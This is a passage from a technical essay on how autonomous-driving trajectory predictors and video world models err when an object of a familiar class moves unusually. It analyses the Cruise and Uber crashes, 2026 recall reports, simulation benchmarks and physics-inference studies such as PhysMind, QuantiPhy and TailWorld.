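On this account, the software had classified the vehicle correctly as an emergency vehicle, and repeating that label would have added nothing. Driving on the wrong side of the road is normal for a fire engine on a call, though unusual for vehicles in general. A model that recognised the fire engine but predicted that it would keep to its own lane would have the right category and the wrong dynamics. The siren would have been evidence that ordinary traffic rules were a poor guide to how the fire engine would move.

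But buildings hid much of the junction, which could explain the collision without any prediction error. A car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 7 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds to stop. If the fire engine appeared less than 1.6 seconds before impact, such a car could not have stopped in time, even with a perfect forecast from the first sighting. If it appeared three or four seconds before, the quality of the forecast could have determined whether they collided.

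Cruise could test this by replaying the sensor recording with the fire engine's true path in place of the predicted one, starting from the moment it became visible. If the simulated car still crashed, occlusion would be a sufficient explanation. If it stopped, a better forecast could have prevented the collision, but the test would not show whether reliance on class had made the forecast bad. Cruise's preliminary analysis did not give the time of first sighting or the paths that its software predicted. It did report more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, so its engineers had many examples of how such vehicles behave.

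### Uber in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash does not meet the first condition, because the software misclassified the woman. It is still worth studying because investigators described the prediction system in far more detail than any recall report does. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that the software generated possible paths from an object's typical goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the system had previously detected it. When an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.

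The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
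| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Most times the software gave her a new label, it had no earlier positions from which to calculate her movement, so it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted her path from a fraction of a second of history and an assumed goal of following the lane. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. As in the braking example, a forecast with no observations of the individual relies entirely on the category. The software returned to relying on the category each time it changed her label and discarded her history, just when uncertainty about the category made her observed motion most useful.

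A forecast that didn't classify objects would probably have done better. The radar first detected the woman about 3 metres from the edge of the median. At a normal walking pace, she would cover another 7 to 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the distance to the lane where the car hit her.

The correct label might also have helped. The software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, but it could still predict from someone's observed velocity that they would cross elsewhere, if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. A stable, correct label could therefore have preserved the history that the forecast needed. So the case fails the first condition, and we can't assume that it meets the second.

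However, an assumption about how pedestrians behave may also have caused the misclassification. The NTSB concluded that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and its designers had not allowed for jaywalking. If so, the software's choice of class depended partly on how it expected members of each class to behave. In the formula that splits a forecast into class and motion, this would corrupt the first factor, p(c | history), as well as the second. Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking during automated driving.

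After the prediction error, a second design decision, called action suppression, then delayed braking. Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. It did not alert the operator at the start of that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

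In Tempe, the emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact. The software had predicted that the woman would stay still and planned to steer around her, but she had moved too far for this to work. It then delayed its response for one second, leaving 0.2 seconds. The software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake at full force just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

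Removing only the one-second delay would have achieved little, because deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber disabled this system in its test vehicles during automated driving. The late, poor forecast thus did not make the crash inevitable. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

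Uber later changed the software to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed action suppression and raised the limit on the rate of change of deceleration to 20 m/s³. When Uber simulated the crash with the newer software, the system correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

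The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because classification, prediction and braking all improved together. Uber could have separated their effects by running the old software with a constant pedestrian label, and then with its original labels but the full tracking history. If the constant label alone had corrected the forecast, the main fault would have been classification; if the history alone had corrected it, the main fault would have been discarding evidence about the pedestrian whenever the software reclassified her.

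### Recalls in 2026

The 2026 recall that most resembles this failure is from Avride, which tests automated cars with a human operator on board. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation that cited 21 incidents, and in August the company recalled software on 223 vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the problem to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The phrase is very similar to Zoox's, but it describes the manoeuvres of Avride's own cars, which could move into a neighbouring lane without giving way. The software might have wrongly forecast the motion of the vehicle in that lane, or its planner might have had a good forecast and left too little room. Avride's remedy restricted when its cars could change lanes, and the report identifies no mispredicted road user, so the recall doesn't establish that a wrong forecast was the cause.

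Three other recalls that year involved unusual surroundings, not wrong forecasts of how a correctly identified road user would move. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars entering flooded roads, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers driving at speed in freeway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke at emergency scenes.

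### How much a recall report can establish

Recall reports include a field for the cause of the defect. Cruise entered "NR" (not reported) in its reports on the articulated bus and the left turn, and Waymo did the same for the towed pickup. Zoox filled in the field, but mostly repeated its description of the defect. None of the four reports gives the model's inputs, its class probabilities or the alternative paths the model considered. The companies hold these records, and without them an outsider usually can't check whether the correct label would have changed the model's forecast.

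Whether a company publishes also depends partly on its negotiations with the regulator. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA suggested that a recall notice was the appropriate way to inform the public about the left-turn collision, and Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". Waymo discussed the towed pickup with NHTSA five times before it filed. A company that found a similar error in simulation, with no collision and no regulator asking questions, might fix it without publishing anything.

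The 300 units in Cruise's bus recall and the 444 in Waymo's are the numbers of automated driving systems running the affected software, not the numbers of errors. Cruise did give a rate for the left turn, one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of that kind. A rate based on one event is imprecise. Even if we treat the turns as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. The rate also includes only errors that ended in a collision. If the other driver had braked, the same wrong forecast would probably have left no public record.

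## How do trajectory predictors handle road users who do not move like the rest of their class?

Researchers need many forecasts with known outcomes to learn how large a predictor's errors usually are with unusual road users, and recall reports don't provide them. Emergency vehicles are an obvious test case because they belong to a familiar class but are allowed to break its rules. Recorded traffic contains only a few encounters with them, so Zhu and colleagues simulated such encounters.

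### Emergency vehicles in simulated traffic

The simulation combines SUMO, which moves traffic through a road network, with CARLA, which turns that movement into continuous steering and braking. An emergency vehicle passes through seven situations, each recorded once for 25 to 45 seconds on the same map. The predictors observe three or five seconds of motion and forecast the next five. This table gives their average displacement error (ADE) in metres:

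| What the emergency vehicle does | Forecasts scored | Constant velocity | Best learned predictor | Average of the seven learned predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives between two queues | 914 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 3.21 |
| Passes as cars merge out of its lane | 1,371 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 3.57 |
| Runs a red light, with traffic going its way | 825 | 0.96 | 2.35 | 3.57 |
| Runs a red light, with crossing traffic | 1,247 | 0.68 | 1.64 | 2.55 |
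| Runs a stop sign, with traffic going its way | 605 | 1.95 | 2.41 | 3.34 |
| Runs a stop sign, with crossing traffic | 340 | 2.86 | 2.50 | 4.82 |
| Turns right using the shoulder | 1,760 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.94 |
| Mean of the seven situations | 7,062 in total | 1.44 | 1.88 | 3.29 |

The "best learned predictor" is DeMo with the RealMotion add-on, which had the lowest overall mean. Other learned predictors did better in some rows, but they beat constant velocity only in the two rows where DeMo with RealMotion also did. The second simple reference, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. It averaged 1.86 metres, also slightly better than the best learned predictor.

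Seven of the nine methods made their largest errors at the stop sign with crossing traffic. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding cars, which have to get through the junction while responding to a vehicle that ignores the usual order. They point out that the shoulder turn was easy to predict even though the emergency vehicle itself moved unusually.

Their settings weaken this explanation. In all four junction situations the siren was off and the other cars followed ordinary traffic control, with no instruction to yield. Those cars might still have braked to avoid a collision, but a simpler explanation is that cars at a stop sign keep stopping and starting. A car that pulls away at 2 m/s² covers 25 metres in five seconds, while the constant-velocity baseline predicts it will cover none. At a red light, a queue may stand still for all five seconds, which the baseline predicts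 perfectly. The baseline also did worst at this stop sign, although it uses neither classes nor right of way.

The learned predictors compared worst with the baseline at the red lights, where the best learned predictor's error was about 2.4 times the baseline's. They may have expected the emergency vehicle to stop as an ordinary car would, which would be a case of right category, wrong dynamics. They may instead have expected the waiting cars to move off too soon, which would just be a mistake about ordinary cars. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, because they pool every vehicle.

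We don't know how much of each score comes from the emergency vehicle. A forecast needs up to five seconds of motion before it and five after, so at ten forecasts a second, a vehicle present throughout a 25-second recording provides about 150. That would be nearly half of the forecasts at the hardest stop sign but less than a tenth of those for the shoulder turn.

### Other reasons to lose to constant velocity

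Three of the seven learned predictors were trained on recordings of highway driving, and their mean errors ranged from 3.05 to 7.08 metres. The other four were trained on the city driving in Argoverse 2, and their mean errors ranged from 1.88 to 2.38 metres. Those four also received five seconds of history, while the highway models received three, so their lower errors may be due to the training data, the longer history, or something else.

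Learned predictors may also struggle with simulated drivers just because they are not human. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tested a planner among simulated cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. A constant-velocity model predicted those cars much more accurately than a learned predictor did, at least over a tenth of a second, and this result was unrelated to emergency vehicles. The ordinary cars in the emergency-vehicle benchmark also follow programmed rules.

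Zhu and colleagues built a setting that could help explain why the learned predictors did worse than constant velocity, but they left it out of the first release. It replays the same roads, traffic and route with an emergency vehicle that has no special privileges. If the learned predictors did worse by the same margin there, the emergency behaviour would not be the reason. Class-typical assumptions would become a much better explanation if the predictors did worse only when the vehicle used its privileges, especially if the emergency vehicle were scored separately.

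The four city-trained predictors also produce six candidate forecasts each. When Zhu and colleagues scored only the best of the six, the mean error fell to between 0.61 and 0.74 metres, about half that of constant velocity. This comparison favours the predictors, because the constant-velocity baseline makes only one forecast. But it does suggest that the predictors often included a forecast close to the true future and gave another a higher probability. A predictor that relied too heavily on how cars usually behave would do this, but so would any predictor facing several plausible futures, and the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

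### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) controls for more of these differences by testing complete driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard situation from the models' training and the other makes a specific change to it. These models steer the car themselves, so the benchmark measures collisions and completed routes instead of forecast errors.

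All seven learned models succeeded less often on the changed routes. The relative drop in success rate ranged from 11.5% to 31.8% and averaged 22.8%. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data lost only 1.8%, so the changed routes were still drivable.

The 17 types of change fall into four categories. The drops below are for a score that combines success with driving quality, averaged over the four models that did best on the standard routes:

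| What changes | Examples | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| The tested car has to do something new | A fully blocked road; pedestrians walking along the lane | 53.6% |
| The appearance or layout of things to steer around | Unfamiliar obstacles; cars parked at odd angles | 33.6% |
| The appearance of things to slow down for | Animals in place of pedestrians; a braking car with no brake lights | 7.2% |
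| Irrelevant objects | Construction in another lane; a crowd on the pavement | 4.4% |

The first category covers the tested car's behaviour, and a drop there can occur without any mistake about another road user. For example, when trucks blocked the whole road, a model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed.

The comparison is also less controlled in this category, because the standard versions of the blocked road and the road with pedestrians walking along it are both empty roads. The drop therefore combines the effect of an unfamiliar situation with the effect of having anything in the way.

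The third category contains the closest match to "right category, wrong dynamics". In the standard situation, an emergency vehicle crosses a junction and takes the tested car's right of way. In the changed version, an ordinary car does. Two models, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, collided noticeably more often in the changed version. Gerstenecker and colleagues infer that both had learned that only emergency vehicles take priority that isn't theirs. This rule would have worked in training, where no other vehicle ever did so.

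PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so perception errors can't explain its collisions. The two versions of the situation differ in the kind of vehicle that takes priority, which makes reliance on class a likely cause. But the benchmark doesn't score forecasts of the other car's path, so PlanT 2.0 may have predicted that path correctly and never learned to brake for an ordinary car in that position.

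The pedestrians walking along the lane also belong to a familiar class but behave unusually. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 on the empty road to 19.7 with the pedestrians present, and it hit them in 87% of cases. However, its written descriptions of the scene often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Those errors probably don't meet the first condition of the criterion, which requires the category to be right.

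A similar mechanism appears in perception with the cars parked at odd angles. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, detected these cars but often gave them the usual orientation of parked cars in CARLA, even though the sensors could measure the actual one. This error concerns the car's present state, not its dynamics, but it could easily lead to a bad forecast if the car moved off.

### Groups within a class

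Many road users, such as wheelchair users, children and e-scooter riders, differ from most of their class less dramatically than an ambulance does. It is hard to find forecasting errors reported separately for these groups. Most work on them is about whether a system detects them.

*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) recorded volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and divided them into nine categories, some of which describe what a person is doing as well as the equipment. For instance, someone walking with a walker and someone resting on one belong to different categories, which is useful for prediction because only the first is likely to move soon. But *PMMA* tested detection and tracking, so its results don't measure how well a predictor would forecast where these people go. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li and Chen, 2023) also studied detection. It tested eight pedestrian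 detectors and found significant unfairness, particularly by age. If a detector misses a child, there is no forecast for that child, which is a different failure from a forecast that treats the child as an adult.

*Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that few recent traffic datasets include e-scooters, and that most of those that do focus on detecting riders or predicting their intentions. *DeepUrban* (2026) presents a drone-filmed dataset for trajectory prediction that includes e-scooters among its 14 types of road user. It describes them as small and capable of high acceleration, so a predictor that grouped them with bicycles could easily underestimate how quickly they pull away.

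The clearest individual examples come from a predictor designed for rare situations. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two of the predictor's failures on nuScenes street data. In the first, a car reversed along a two-way road, but the predictor forecast that it would drive forward, as cars nearly always do. In the second, a car stood at an angle that suggested it was about to back into a parking space. The predictor forecast that it would reverse, but the car moved forward slightly to adjust its position.

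The first error looks like right category, wrong dynamics if the car had already begun to reverse when the forecast started. If it had not, the predictor may have had no evidence to use. The second error is the opposite, because the predictor gave too much weight to a sign of unusual behaviour. Making a predictor depart from the class average more readily will probably cause more errors of the second kind.

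*Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling* (Wang, He and Zhou, 2026) measured the effect of training on cyclists as a single class, using bike-share trips in Jersey City from 2016 to 2020. A simple statistical model trained on all riders overestimated the step length of elderly riders' trips by 4.5% and their dwell time by 8.9%. A model trained only on elderly riders had substantially lower errors on most measures. This is good evidence that the class average was wrong for elderly riders, but the models generated synthetic trips and did not forecast where a particular rider would go next. A model of elderly riders would also be wrong for an elderly rider who cycles very differently from the rest of that group.

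An undated study, *A deep neural network approach for pedestrian trajectory prediction*, added a separate module for disability to a trajectory predictor. The predictor was trained on data from large walking experiments that included people with disabilities, and it predicted pedestrians' paths more accurately than the leading models it was compared with. The improvement could come from the module or from training on suitable data. Training the same network on the same data without the module could separate the two effects.

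De Almeida and colleagues tested whether role labels improved predictions of how people moved around a mock industrial hall. Without labels, one network's average displacement error was 0.65 metres for people carrying a bucket and 0.79 metres for people visiting alone. With labels, the errors fell to 0.60 and 0.75 metres. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so knowing the role did not make lone visitors as predictable as people carrying a bucket.

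Predictor performance also varies by place. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025) tested existing predictors on pedestrians in Indian traffic. Compared with standard datasets, performance at predicting whether someone would cross dropped by up to 15%, and errors in predicted paths increased. People there may well cross differently, but the recordings also contain more lighting changes and more hidden pedestrians, which could also explain the worse results.

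### How an average hides a rare group

A rare group barely affects a predictor's average error, in training or in testing. Suppose one in 100 members of the class "cyclist" is riding an e-scooter. The predictor forecasts that every rider pulls away from a standstill at 1 m/s², which is about right for bicycles, but the e-scooters accelerate at 2 m/s². After four seconds, an e-scooter has travelled 16 metres, while the forecast puts it at 8. If the final displacement error (FDE) is 1 metre for bicycles and 8 metres for e-scooters, the class average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8 = 1.07 metres, only 7 centimetres more than for bicycles alone.

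The average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model reduces the error for bicycles to 0.9 metres but increases it for e-scooters to 10 metres. Its class average is 0.99 metres, so it would rank above the first model on a leaderboard, even though it is worse for e-scooter riders, whom the first model already predicted badly.

A low mean error can include some very large errors, as in the shoulder turn in the emergency-vehicle benchmark. Constant-velocity prediction had a mean FDE of 2.08 metres there, but Zhu and colleagues also report a root-mean-square error of 4.82 metres at the same moment. The root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight, and the two figures would be equal if every forecast had the same error. For example, both figures would result if 81% of forecasts were exactly right and 19% were wrong by about 11 metres. The true errors are surely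 less neatly split, but some must be far larger than 2 metres. Without separate scores for the emergency vehicle, we can't tell whether the large errors were in forecasts of its turn.

The result also depends on how the benchmark weights its forecasts. Its headline average counts each situation equally, so the stop sign with the largest errors gets a seventh of the weight but supplies only 5% of the forecasts. Constant velocity still has the lower error if each forecast counts equally, but its error falls from 1.44 to 1.19 metres, and the lowest error for a learned predictor falls from 1.88 to 1.67 metres.

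Some researchers now report the number of large errors as well as the average error. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) counts the forecasts with an ADE above a metre. Training a network with a loss designed for safety reduced the mean ADE by only about 10%, from 0.210 to 0.190 metres, but reduced the number of these forecasts by 35%, from 247 to 161.

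Another approach is to divide the results by type of motion. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026) reports separate errors for people who are walking steadily, turning, speeding up or slowing down, so that easy straight-line walking doesn't dominate. But it gives the median error for each type, which describes a typical case and is even less sensitive to a rare group than the mean. If the e-scooter error in the example rose from 8 metres to 80, the median for the class would stay the same.

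*SAIL* (2026) sorts forecasts by their final error and reports separate results for the worst 1% to 5%. These results show how large the worst errors are, but not which kinds of road users they involve. Wheelchair users could make up half of the worst 1%, and the results would not reveal it. A group could also consistently have twice the usual error and never reach the worst 5%. Finding either pattern requires group labels in the test data, even if the predictor never receives them. It also requires enough people from the group. If a group makes up 1% of a class, a test set with 1,000 members of that class will include only about ten people from the group.

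## Do world models predict from what they see an object do or from what is usual?

Researchers rarely know the true dynamics of a vehicle on a real road, but in a simulator they can set them. They can make two balls that look identical, give one more bounce, show a model how each behaves and check whether its forecasts differ. Such tests show that models often make poor use of what they have seen an object do. It is harder to show that they predict from what is usual instead.

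### Properties that only motion reveals

*Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is an early test with four latent parameters: mass, friction, elasticity and deformability. In one scenario, a domino topples into another, and the second domino's movement shows whether it is heavy or light. A curtain then hides the scene and opens on a new arrangement of the dominoes. The model has to predict whether a red object will hit a yellow one after the video ends.

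The videos come in pairs that look identical when the prediction phase starts but differ in the hidden property and in the outcome. A model that relies on appearance gives the same answer for both and gets one right, so its accuracy is 50%.

Tung and colleagues tested each model with and without the opening footage that reveals the property. Six models that worked from video scored between 53.4% and 56.7% with the footage, and between 52.5% and 56.2% without it. None gained more than 1.3 percentage points from the footage. Each score comes from 768 trials and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so these gains could easily be noise. The task was also hard for people, who averaged about 60%.

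A seventh model, DPI-Net, improved from 60.1% to 75.9% on the mass trials. Tung and colleagues suggest it may have learned to infer mass. But DPI-Net received the objects' true positions and hidden properties from the simulator, so its improvement is weak evidence that a model can work out mass by watching.

The researchers also showed the models the whole event, including whether the two objects touched. Even then, the six video models answered only 55.5% to 65.1% of the questions correctly. If a model can't report a collision that is in its input, we can't infer much from its failure to predict one about how it weighs evidence against typical behaviour. These models had also trained on only 2,000 videos per property, and the test videos lasted 13 to 20 seconds, longer than such models usually handle.

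Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems on the benchmark in *PhysMind*. They used only five categories, all with rigid objects, and 384 trials in total, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. Their system, PhysMind, reconstructs the objects and their paths in three dimensions. It then fits friction, bounciness and mass ratios to the observed motion and runs the fitted physics forward. When the video doesn't reveal a property, such as the relative mass of two objects that have never touched, PhysMind uses typical values and similar-looking objects to estimate it.

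PhysMind answered 59.6% of the trials correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best general model tested, reached 58.1%, a difference of six trials. PhysMind uses Google's Gemini-3-Flash to interpret scenes and questions, and Gemini-3-Flash scored 51.6% on its own.

Yang and colleagues also report how often each system got both videos in a pair right. PhysMind did so for 27.1% of pairs and GPT-5.5 for 22.4%, against 22.9% for random guessing, which makes GPT-5.5 look no better than chance. But the two videos in a pair always have opposite outcomes, so a system that gets only one right has given the same answer to both. The published percentages therefore imply these counts for the 192 pairs:

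| System | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMind | 52 | 125 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 | 137 | 12 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 28 | 142 | 22 |
| Random guessing | 44 | 100 | 48 |

PhysMind and GPT-5.5 each gave the same answer for both items in at least about two-thirds of the pairs, as a model relying on appearance would. When a system's two answers differed, they were correct about three and a half times as often as they were reversed, while random guesses were correct and reversed about equally often. Both systems therefore seem to have used the objects' motion, but only in a minority of pairs.

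PhysMind's identical answers probably have other causes besides reliance on typical values. Yang and colleagues manually reviewed its errors on another benchmark and attributed 92% of them to faults in reconstructing the scene or fitting its motion, such as inaccurate object paths and wrong collision times.

### Which attributes a video model follows

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simple two-dimensional scenes, such as a ball moving at constant speed. The generator received three frames, enough to show the speed, and produced the rest. At speeds within its training range, one of the larger models had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the measuring method's own error of 0.010. At speeds outside that range, the error was 0.427. Neither a hundred times more videos nor a larger network reliably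 reduced it.

In another experiment, the training videos contained only slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4). When the first three frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the ranges usual in training, even though the frames were direct evidence of its speed. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the two ranges, most of these errors disappeared.

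Kang and colleagues also tested which attribute a generator followed when two conflicted. For example, they trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, and then started a video with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed into the shape that had gone with that colour in training. From six such comparisons, they concluded that the generator followed colour most strongly, then size, velocity and shape.

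The generator treated colour like a class label and gave it more weight than a ball's observed velocity, which is a problem for anyone who wants forecasts based on observed motion. If balls of one colour had always been fast in training, a slow ball of that colour tended to speed up once the generator began predicting its motion.

However, colour always matched speed in training, so relying on colour had not made the generator's predictions worse. All the balls also had the same density, so their mass could be inferred from their size. The experiments show that appearance can override visible motion, but they don't test whether a model can infer a hidden property.

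More varied training did help in a more complex setting, where objects of several kinds fell and collided. Kang and colleagues increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60 and the number of videos tenfold. On new combinations, the share of generated videos that human judges considered physically implausible fell from 67% to 10%.

### When the stated size is absurd

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video in words. These models don't generate future scenes, but their numerical answers can show which information they used. Each question gives one measurement and asks for another. For example, a question might give a car's length as 5.67 metres and ask for its width. If the length covers 135 pixels, each pixel represents 4.2 centimetres, so a width of 58 pixels is 2.44 metres.

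For a counterfactual test, Li and colleagues multiplied the stated size, speed or acceleration in 161 of these questions by ten different factors, from 0.001 to 700. They left the video unchanged, so the correct answer scaled by the same factor. They scored each answer by its relative error, with partial credit for being close.

Li and colleagues write that most models' scores fell by 80%, and the strongest model's by 70%, but their results table shows smaller falls for the leading models. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1 fell 73%, from 56.1 to 15.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 51%, from 60.9 to 29.9, and xAI's Grok 4.1 fell 33%, from 47.5 to 31.6.

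They conclude that the answers stayed close to real-world magnitudes, whatever numbers were in the prompt. But a model that answered every original question perfectly and then ignored the new numbers would score at most about 1 out of 100, because every answer would be wrong by a factor of five or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.9, so it must have followed the altered number, at least roughly, on many questions.

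It may also be sensible to ignore an absurd number. If a prompt gives a car's length as 5,670 metres, a typing error is far more likely than a car of that size. In one example, ChatGPT-5.1 wrote in its reasoning that this length was implausible, then used the typical proportions of a car. The prompts did not mark the altered number as hypothetical, and they asked for only a number and a unit, which left the models no room to question the measurement.

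The results don't answer this objection, because the test included no mild changes. A car could plausibly be 5 or 7 metres long, so at those lengths implausibility would not justify a model sticking to its usual estimate. The factors closest to 1 were 0.2 and 5, which would make the same car 1.1 or 28 metres long. A fivefold change might be believable for a less familiar object, but Li and colleagues pool the scores for all ten factors, so we can't tell whether the models did better with a factor of 5 than with 700.

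Li and colleagues also tested models without the video, using the original text rather than absurd prompts. Grok 4.1's score fell only from 47.5 to 44.3, while ChatGPT-5.1's fell from 56.1 to 39.0. These models could therefore get much of their original score from the text and their general knowledge alone.

In the other result, ChatGPT-5.1 received a video of a simulated basketball accelerating at only about 1 m/s², along with the ball's true diameter. It answered 9.8 m/s², the usual value for a falling object on Earth. A ball dropped from rest falls about 11 metres in 1.5 seconds under normal gravity, but only about 1.1 metres at 1 m/s², so the video would have clearly contradicted the answer. This looks like right category, wrong dynamics. However, Li and colleagues selected this single example after running the model several times, and the model's behaviour varied between runs. All these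 models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Two futures from one starting state

Xiao and colleagues' TailWorld benchmark can measure more directly whether a model predicts from what it sees an object do or from what is usual. In its simulated two-dimensional scenes, a disc collides with a movable round pillar. The collision rule depends on bounciness, the ratio of the two masses, or both, and the objects look the same under every rule. A calibration video of up to six seconds shows the model a collision under the current rule. The model then sees the first half second of a new run and has to predict the next five seconds. The new run has different starting positions and speeds, so copying the path in the calibration video wouldn't work.

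For each new run, the simulator produces two reference futures from the same starting positions and speeds. One follows the rule in the calibration video, and the other follows a rule that was common in training.

Suppose the disc moves at 1 metre per second and hits a stationary pillar of equal mass head-on. Physicists measure bounciness by the coefficient of restitution e, the speed at which two objects separate divided by the speed at which they approached. After the collision, the disc moves at (1 − e)/2 metres per second. In the next four seconds, it travels 0.2 metres under a common rule of e = 0.9 and 1.8 metres under a rare rule of e = 0.1.

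If the calibration video shows the rare rule and the model predicts 0.3 metres, it has followed the common rule despite the evidence. A prediction of 1 metre is halfway between the two futures, so the model may have averaged them. A prediction of 4 metres would mean that the disc went through the pillar without slowing down, so the model has failed to represent the collision. The error is 1.5 metres in the first case and 2.2 metres in the last, but only the first suggests that the model predicts from what is usual.

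Xiao and colleagues also vary the frequency of the common rules. Rare rules always make up 5% of the training samples, while common ones make up 5%, 20% or 80%, or 1, 4 or 16 times as much. If a model gets worse at rare rules as the common ones become more frequent, this can't be because it saw fewer rare examples. But all other rules together shrink from 90% of the samples to 15%, so the training also becomes less varied, which could matter too, given what Kang and colleagues found about variety.

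### How RIFT chooses between rules

Xiao and colleagues propose a method called Rule Inference for Transfer (RIFT), which works out the rule from the calibration video and then applies it to the new run. It predicts the next position of the objects as:

p̂ₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + b(sₜ) + A(sₜ)z

The first two terms, 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁, are the constant-velocity baseline. The rest is a correction, which depends on sₜ, the recent motion and layout of the scene. The part b(sₜ) is the same under every rule. The vector z represents the rule, and the matrix A(sₜ) determines the rule's effect in the current situation. For example, bounciness matters during a collision but not while the disc moves freely. A neural network computes b and A, and z stays the same throughout an environment.

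In the calibration video, the actual next position is known. RIFT subtracts the constant-velocity forecast and b(sₜ) from it, and the remainder should equal A(sₜ)z. Each time step therefore gives a linear equation for z, and RIFT finds the z that best fits all of them.

A short video may leave several values of z almost equally plausible, so RIFT also uses a library of rules fitted to its training environments. It adjusts each rule to fit the calibration video and calculates a penalty E, which increases with the remaining error and the size of the adjustment. It then selects the rule with the lowest E − τ log n, where n is how often the rule's environment appeared in training and τ is the weight on that frequency (not the spread between cars, as in the braking example).

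For a common rule h and a rare rule l, RIFT prefers the rare one when

E_h − E_l > τ log(n_h / n_l)

Suppose the common rule appeared 16 times as often as the rare one, and the costs are 5 for the common rule and 3 for the rare rule. The rare rule fits better by 2. With τ = 1, it would have to fit better by more than log 16, or about 2.77, so RIFT selects the common rule. With τ = 0.5, the threshold drops to about 1.39, so RIFT selects the rare rule.

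Setting τ to zero removes this threshold, but not every effect of training frequency. The network that computes b and A learned from the same unbalanced data, so it may model collisions under common rules more accurately. This could give common rules a lower cost even when τ is zero.

Xiao and colleagues compared RIFT with five other methods that adapt to a demonstration and trained on the benchmark's data, and with two large pretrained video generators, Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan2.2. These are their average displacement errors (ADE) in metres:

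| Method | Two-dimensional scenes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Best of the five other adaptive methods | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

RIFT's advantage seems to come from the calibration video. Without one, its errors were higher than its competitors', but a clip that ended 0.6 seconds after the first collision was enough to bring them lower. When Xiao and colleagues kept the new run fixed and changed only the rule in the calibration video, RIFT's predictions moved in the right direction in every valid test.

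### Does the evidence support TailWorld's title?

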